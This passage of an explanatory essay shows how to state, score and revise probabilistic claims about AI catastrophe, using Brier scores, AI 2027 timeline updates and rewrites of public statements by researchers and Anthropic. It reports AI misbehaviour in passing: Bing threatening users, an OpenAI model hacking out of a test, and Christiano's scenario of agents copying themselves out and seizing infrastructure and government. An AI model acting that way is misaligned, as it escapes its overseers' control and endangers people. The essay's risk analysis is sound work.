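*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence they need. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to share it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record may reveal little about rare disasters. The space shuttle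 Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine straight successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while requirements to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks are process rules. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these would produce evidence. They list 15 aims for process rules, including protection for whistleblowers.

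They also compare demands for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and criticise five of the 17 authors for not disclosing industry ties. Those companies' history shows that an industry can misuse such demands. But by the 1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking kills, while the evidence on AI catastrophe is thin. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

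The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani and many of his co-authors have since recommended that governments require companies to disclose more about safety, protect independent researchers and monitor harm after a model's release. These are largely process rules. The remaining disagreement is partly about cost. Casper and colleagues think the burden of registering a model is negligible compared with the risks. Frazier reports that start-ups doubt whether exemptions for smaller companies spare them the cost of complying with AI laws. Legislators could reduce this disagreement by measuring the cost of the first such laws.

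The evidence a policy needs should depend on how much harm the policy would do if the warning were wrong, and on how easily a government could reverse it. A reporting rule that expires after three years needs much less evidence than a permanent worldwide ban. The same test applies to doing nothing, since the consequences would also be hard to reverse if the catastrophe happened.

### Two ways to reason backwards

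People sometimes choose a policy first and then adjust the probability to fit. A campaigner who believes the risk is 2% may say 20% because she wants a pause. If a pause is worthwhile at 2%, she can make that case honestly. Otherwise, she is persuading people to accept a pause they would reject if they knew what she really believed.

The opposite error is to deny a risk because one dislikes the remedy. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans the same scientific forecast of global warming and asked whether they agreed with it. Among Republicans who had read about a free-market solution, 55% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had read about government regulation. Someone who opposes a pause on AI can say, "I think the risk is about 1%, but a pause would make it worse by moving the work abroad." Other people can then examine the claim about moving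 abroad, which they couldn't do if the speaker had only called the risk a fantasy.

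## Revising in public and being judged by results

A speaker who picks a probability to suit a policy may get away with it once. It is harder to keep up for years if the speaker publishes each estimate with a date and someone else scores it.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecaster's record is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Count each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares over N forecasts, where p is the probability and o the outcome:

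Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Brier's original version gives double these figures, and some researchers still use it.)

Suppose several people estimate the chance that each of ten software products will suffer a serious break-in within a year, and one product does.

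| Forecast | Square for each of the nine safe products | Square for the tenth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every product | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 90% for every product | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0% for every product | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 60% for the tenth, 5% for the rest | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.018 |

The forecaster who said 10% easily beats the one who said 90%, but only narrowly beats the one who thought a break-in impossible. The forecaster who could tell the products apart does best because of that ability, a skill that calibration alone doesn't measure.

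The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating a 2% risk to 20% or playing down a 20% risk to 2% therefore worsens the expected score.

Real forecasters' scores often differ only slightly. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests language models and people on questions whose outcomes aren't yet known, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. In that time the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd, so a forecaster's rank can change a lot even when scores barely differ.

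### Why one quiet decade barely tests a 10% warning

If someone gives a disaster a 10% chance and it does not happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. A rival who said 1% scores 0.0001, but both expected no disaster, so the result does little to show who was right. A reader who initially thought either forecast equally likely to be right should still give the 10% forecast a 48% chance of being the right one. If the two forecasts had been 90% and 10%, the same result would have cut the reader's trust in the higher one from 50% to 10%. Critics can fairly hold a failed deadline against someone who was nearly certain, but it would take 29 unrelated 10% warnings, with no disaster after any of them, before the chance of such a run under accurate forecasts fell below 5%.

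People can score an extinction forecast only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect score and everyone else gets a worse one, even if the real chance was 50%. Scoring people on such a forecast would therefore reward them for saying zero.

Forecasters can partly get round this problem by saying what they expect to see earlier. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 60% chance that testers will find some warning sign by 2028, and a sceptic gives 10%. A reader who was evenly split between them should move to 86% in favour of the researcher's view if the sign appears, and to 31% if it doesn't. Either result is much stronger evidence than ten years without extinction.

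A forecasting question can show which side is more accurate only if the two sides give different forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. The outcome will count towards each person's record, but it won't favour either group. A good record on short-term questions is also limited evidence about long-term ones, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

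### Two scorecards with opposite verdicts

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades famous claims about AI, listed five settled predictions by 4 September 2026. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. A reader could easily conclude that people exaggerate what AI will do.

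Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the opposite conclusion from 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months. He included his own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype but which also turned out too slow.

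The two results are compatible. The website picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and grading forecasts as hit or miss counts one that was a few months early the same as one that was wrong altogether. Five cases is also a very small sample. Anyone who quotes a scorecard should say how its makers chose the forecasts and whether the forecasters had given probabilities.

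The choice of forecasters also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest with 421 entrants, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their results are a useful test of people who already follow AI closely, but with so many entrants, a top score in one year may be due to luck.

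### GPT-2 and crying wolf

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, also in August. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

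People who doubt later warnings often cite the staged release as an AI company's false alarm. It probably did not prevent a disaster, because others had a similar model within six months and little happened. But OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, and said at the time that it was unsure the decision was right. It was also wrong mainly about the date, since people have used later models for all three purposes. If OpenAI had written "we think there is a 10% chance that someone uses this model for a large disinformation campaign within a year", people could have judged that forecast against what happened.

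The comparison with GPT-2 is weak evidence against Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. By then, outside testers had measured a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, while nobody had comparable evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

The best data on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings come from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that people respond less to warnings when many earlier ones were false alarms.

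The effect does not appear everywhere. In the summer of 1996, officials urged people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for two hurricanes, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second hurricane. In a laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of freezing.

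Warnings about AI are much less frequent than tornado warnings, come from many different people, and seldom tell anyone to do something that night. The experiment's numbers therefore don't apply to AI, but it gives a practical reason to publish the probability, because a person who heard "10%" has less cause to feel deceived when nothing happens than a person who heard "this will happen". Reassurance can also reduce trust. A 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes.

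### How the "AI 2027" dates moved

The *AI 2027* scenario has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its milestones also changed, so not all the rows below are comparable.

| When | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Around publication, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| A later revision | AI that does research autonomously | Early 2030s |
| | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
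| First quarter of 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same (all the update's authors) | 2027 |

When the dates moved later, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported. Many readers had taken 2027 as a firm prediction, although it was only a central estimate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again and reminded readers that the team had promised to update in both directions.

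In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecast dates only slightly but criticised their own method. They had been extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI could finish, and admitted that this approach had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what length would mean that AI could replace programmers, or whether any finite length would. They added a second method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

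The large change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They published the failure, listed possible causes, said they could not reach strong conclusions about which was right, and asked readers to report mistakes.

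They also estimated the date in several other ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their own model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. Several of these methods use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. When a model gives a result a very low probability, either the model or the result may be wrong. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, there is a much smaller discrepancy to explain.

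The authors want companies to pause, which gives them a reason to prefer early dates. But they also published later dates, even though doing so weakened their case. This is good reason to think they follow the evidence as they see it, though it doesn't show that they are right about 2027.

A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise her estimate should raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. All three updates in 2026 moved the same way, which is a weak sign that the team had been reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that forecasters in general were too slow and should have made many of these changes months before METR's report. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

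### Sentinel's five forecasters

Sentinel, a group that publishes regular forecasts of large-scale risks, asked its members when an AI system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Its estimate earlier in 2026 was 2031. When a reader asked for the individual answers, Sentinel gave five medians: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. It had first published 2039 as the group's figure, then crossed it out and said it was a mistake.

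*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the group's date has since moved to about 2028. The median of such a small group can be fragile. If the person who said 2031 had said 2037, the group's date would have moved by six years. The move to 2028 is sturdier because, if the same five people answered, at least three must have given roughly that year or an earlier one. Sentinel's definition is looser than the AI Futures Project's, and one reader said his own date could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away depending on the definition. The two groups' dates therefore support each other less than a headline might suggest.

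### Sceptics who changed their minds

Some people who doubted rapid progress have revised their views just as openly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and programmer, called AI agents "slop". Two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Neither statement included a probability or a date, so nobody can score them. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who had long argued that progress would be slower than the AI labs expected, now expects superintelligence by 2030, as Mowshowitz notes.

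Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, moved the other way. He had written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but within weeks he said he had become "less and less comfortable" with that position. He gives reasons that others can check. METR's evidence is about how far AI can automate AI research, while many sceptics expect progress to stall later, when AI has to learn from data in other fields. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up.

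All three revised their views about how capable AI is or will soon be, which is only one step towards a catastrophe. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* also covers the other steps. Its author gives a 30% chance that developers could identify and contain a rogue superintelligence in time, and is more hopeful about this than a year earlier because dangers now seem likely to emerge gradually. For another step, the essay reports that nothing in the past year changed the estimate much. Publishing this is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a forecaster has reconsidered a figure or forgotten it.

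### A form for recording a claim

Davila Montenegro (2026) writes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a credible forecast should reveal its assumptions and explain "which observations would change it". A speaker can do this in a few lines. The figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Wording | By the end of 2028, METR or a similar independent group reports that an AI model on public sale can copy itself to outside computers and avoid being shut down |
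| Who decides | Two named people, one from each side of the argument, and a third if they disagree |
| Probability | 25% |
| Confidence | Low, because few groups have tested this and new models appear every few months |
| What would change it | A major test due next summer: 50% if a model passes most stages, 19% if none does |
| Revisions | Each new figure with its date and reason, leaving the old one visible |

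The two possible figures for next summer, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the present one. If the forecaster thinks a model has a 20% chance of passing most stages, the average is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 19%, or about 25%. Someone who plans to raise the figure after bad news but not to lower it after good news is making a mistake and will drift towards alarm, while a sceptic who plans only to lower it will drift towards complacency.

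It also helps to review the claim on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because people who review it only after a frightening incident tend to overlook the evidence from quiet months.

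## Checking a statement line by line

The steps that help someone prepare a claim about AI also help a reader check one. They reduce to ten questions:

1. Is the speaker giving their own estimate or reporting what other people believe?
2. Which outcome do they mean, and how bad must it be to count?
3. By what date?
4. What are they assuming, and is the figure the total risk or only the risk that AI adds?
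5. How likely do they think it is, as a number or a range?
6. What steps lead from today's AI to the harm?
7. What evidence do they have, and which step does it concern?
8. How confident are they, and how far do other informed people disagree?
9. What would change their estimate?
10. If they want a policy, why would it reduce the risk?

A social media post is too short to answer all ten questions. But the outcome, the date and the probability take only a few words, so a speaker has little excuse for leaving them out. The steps and the evidence can go in a linked article.

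The rewritten statements below keep each speaker's view. X, Y and Z stand in for figures the speaker has not given, because inventing a number would change the claim.

### Coxon on what his colleagues believe

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is testimony about other people's forecast, and not quite a forecast of Coxon's own. Marcus assesses the testimony and the forecast separately. He accepts that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, knows enough to describe common thinking there, but he doesn't accept that people at these companies have much expertise outside their technical work.

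The testimony has good support. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from eight other researchers and executives within about three days. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

"The people building AI" is still too broad, since researchers who disagreed had less reason to reply. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports that Arun Rao, who builds machine-learning systems and teaches at UCLA, thinks such views are common at Anthropic, less common at OpenAI, and unusual at DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers. An anonymous survey of each company's staff would be better evidence than Rao's impression or Coxon's.

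The forecast is much weaker. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% both believe that AI "could" kill everyone. The date is also slightly unclear, because some people end the decade in 2029 and others in 2030. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. The hacking is evidence about whether a model will go beyond its instructions, which is an early step, but it doesn't help explain how everyone would die.

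The best follow-up question is, "What probabilities have your colleagues given you, and what is yours?" With the answers, Coxon could write:

> Many of the researchers I worked with at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. The probabilities they gave me ranged from X% to Y%. Mine is Z%.

### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Hubinger answered more of the questions. He gave his own estimate, not Anthropic's, of the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036. In a follow-up post, he added that today's Claude models pose little risk and that he fears superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself.

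His 10% is consistent with his calling the present risk low, because it is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which he reviewed as one of two internal reviewers, also found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models in use in the summer of 2025 would act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

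Journalists changed Hubinger's claim when they merged it with Coxon's. Axios opened its report by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger had written "within the next decade". At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years is only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so a reader who attached his 10% to Coxon's date would more than double the risk by then. The 4% is a check on the headline and not Hubinger's own estimate. If he expects superintelligence by 2029, most of his 10% could fall within this decade.

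The title of computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* further changes the claim, turning an estimate of a danger by one employee, Hubinger, into a threat by his employer. Newport usefully tries to specify the kind of system at issue, and settles on AI agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision for days at a time, like those in the summer's hacking incidents. He thinks companies could simply stop developing them. Hubinger's follow-up post shows that he meant something else. Newport doubts that such agents could ever become superintelligent on their own, so he and Hubinger disagree about an earlier step in the argument than the title suggests.

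Hubinger did not explain why he put the risk at more than 10%. His stated reason is that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This is a good reason to think the risk is more than negligible, but it fits 5% or 60% as well as 10%. His figure also has no upper limit. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at it, and he is right that reporters should have asked.

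They could have asked, "How likely is superintelligence by 2036, and how likely is it to kill everyone if it arrives?" If Hubinger answered 50% to the first part, his total would imply more than 20% for the second, assuming the danger comes only from superintelligence. A fuller version of his post would be:

> I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills every human by September 2036. Today's models pose little risk. I am worried about superintelligence, which could emerge once AI can improve itself, because we have no plan for aligning it and are not clearly on track to get one. This is my own judgement and not Anthropic's, and I can't calculate the probability from past cases.

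Everything except the final clause comes from his two posts.

### Christiano's "high risk" of a takeover

In November, Paul Christiano gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

He defined the outcome unusually well. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but his definition also includes a takeover that kills nobody.

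"High risk" is vague by itself, so the figures he gave afterwards matter. He gave one in the lecture and two more a week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

| Period | Assumption | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
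| One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow development much | "Significantly more than" 10% |

These figures are consistent, since a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year at a constant rate, significantly more than 10%. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 20% with no three-year limit, so he has become much more worried.

"More like 10% than 1%" is a rough statement. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so Christiano seems to be ruling out figures below that, but not 5% or 20%. Constantin's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), makes the estimate sound firmer. It also gives Christiano's position at OpenAI, though Constantin explains in the article that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. The subheading of *Driverless*, that AI "will probably kill most of us",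 is far stronger than Christiano's opening warning.

Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Like Soares's similar line, this implies that AI will cause at least about one American death in six. A 50% chance of a takeover is enough only if a takeover would kill, on average, at least a third of humanity. Christiano may believe that, or he may be counting takeovers after 2029, but "many people would die" does not show which.

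Christiano did describe the steps, which Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In his account, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government. Häggström adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

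Much of his recent evidence is about how fast AI is advancing. Constantin reports that he cited METR's findings on Anthropic's faster progress and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. These are good reasons to expect superintelligence sooner, but much weaker evidence that it would seize power. For that, he relies more on his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence arriving within the year would have at least a 30% chance of taking over in that same year.

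Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He argues that if a company slowed down later for safety, a rival government could steal its methods and race ahead. As evidence, he cites recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by "extremely unsophisticated actors". This argument can be right even if his takeover estimate is far too high. He admits that few people share his view.

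An interviewer should ask him for a three-year figure that allows for the slowdown he hopes governments will impose. Until then, the fairest short version is:

> If companies develop AI as fast as they can, I think there is about a 50% chance that AI systems take control from humans by November 2029 and nobody can stop them. If that happened, it is reasonably likely that many people would die. I don't have a precise figure that allows for a slowdown, but I think the risk over the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. The timing is very uncertain, and I am speaking for myself.

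### Marcus's "not going to"

Marcus headlined his reply to Coxon "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". The outcome and the date are clear. The probability is less clear, because people say "not going to" about anything they consider unlikely enough to ignore, even if they don't think it's impossible. A chance of one in 100 would mean 83 million expected deaths and one in a million would mean 8,300, and readers can't tell which chance Marcus would ignore.

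His earlier writing suggests that he does not mean the chance of extinction is zero. In 2023 Marcus wrote in *p(doom)* that nobody had a solid case that the chance was zero, or even vanishingly small. He found it hard to think of a realistic scenario in which everyone dies, but warned that arguments from a lack of imagination have a poor record. He also distinguished extinction from a catastrophe that kills at least 1% of the population, which he thought much more likely. In October 2026, as Moriarty reported, he predicted that AI would cause deaths, so he is denying only extinction in his headline.

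Marcus says that machines are not yet superintelligent, and that he does not believe they are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. These are strong reasons to expect no extinction this month, but weaker reasons to expect none by the end of 2030, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI progress. He also points out that people live in every part of the world, and doubts that even a nuclear war would kill them all. This reason depends less on how fast AI improves, so someone who expects superintelligence next year could still find it persuasive, although a superintelligent system might be more thorough than a war.

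His complaint that nobody has convincingly explained the last step is an objection to other people's arguments. The lack of a convincing explanation lowers the probability somewhat, since a likely event would probably be easier to explain, but it cannot bring the probability close to zero.

He should get the same question as Hubinger: what is the number, and how did he reach it? One possible comparison is the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.02% by the end of 2030, or one in 5,000. Assuming Marcus still holds his 2023 views, he could write:

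> I think the chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2030 is below X%, though not zero. Machines are not yet superintelligent, and nobody has convincingly explained how they could kill people in every part of the world. A disaster that kills 1% of humanity is much more likely, and AI is already doing harm.

The headline of Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) is harder to defend. "Fantasies" implies a probability near zero, but Ball doesn't give one. He faults Hubinger for giving a number without deriving it, but his own evidence is mostly about how poor the warnings were. The most relevant evidence comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that an OpenAI model was able to hack its way out of a test because engineers had switched off its safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet.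 She adds that they could have shut it down at any time. That is reassuring about today's models when staff are attentive, but it leaves open whether people could shut down a much more capable system, which is the step Hubinger is worried about.

Ball could keep his point by writing that nobody has given a good reason to believe the 10%, and that fraud and deepfakes need legislation now whether or not the figure is right.

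### Anthropic's "low"

The same questions apply to reassurance from a company. In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Its earlier ratings, including those published in February and April, used similar words.

| Rating published | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
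| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

The company deserves credit for disclosing that the risk had risen. It attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But its statement doesn't give the size of the increase, which could have been from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.5% to 5%.

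The Anthropic report calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have it. If those phrases mean 5% and 60%, the risk by this route is at most 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is at most 0.2%. The difference matters because many people would call a 0.2% chance of catastrophe low, but few would say that of 2%.

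The rating is also narrower than it sounds. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers models as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5, and deals with misuse for chemical and biological weapons separately. METR's reviewers agreed that the misalignment risk was low but doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An assurance also depends on whether the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported another disclosure from the August report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not work on contractors' chats. This concerns misuse rather than misalignment, but during that time anyone who accepted the company's account of its filters was relying on protection that those chats didn't have.

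Two questions would help most: "What probability would have made you write 'moderate'?" and "How do you check that each safeguard is switched on?" A more informative assurance would be:

> We think there is less than an X% chance that the models we had on 15 July 2026 will help cause a catastrophe within a year by acting against our intentions. This is higher than our February estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The estimate excludes deliberate misuse and later models. Outside reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but were not confident that our methods would detect a higher risk.

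### When hedging removes the claim

An editor who has absorbed all this advice may overdo it. Here is a bad rewrite of Hubinger's post:

> Some experts have suggested that advanced AI could pose significant risks under certain circumstances, but there is considerable uncertainty, and further research may be useful.

Marcus could agree with this sentence as readily as Hubinger could. The editor has removed the outcome, the date, the number and the reason, and has credited "some experts" with an opinion that one man gave as his own. "Could potentially" expresses the same doubt twice. An editor can quickly check for lost content by asking whether the speaker's main opponent would object to the sentence. If not, it no longer contains the speaker's view.

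Coxon made a similar accusation against senior people at AI companies, writing that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check how common this is, but a journalist can ask an executive whether they would give a colleague the same probability. If someone privately puts the risk at 20% but publicly speaks only of "challenges", they are giving the public a reassurance they do not believe.

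Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted a more useful hedge in September. He said clearly that he didn't know his probability of one outcome, literal extinction, but added that, at the current pace, humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Taken literally, this means that a bad outcome of some kind is more likely than not, although it sounds milder than Hubinger's post because it gives no number and doesn't predict that everyone will die. Readers can't tell whether Wolfe is more or less worried than Hubinger unless he says which outcomes he had in mind.
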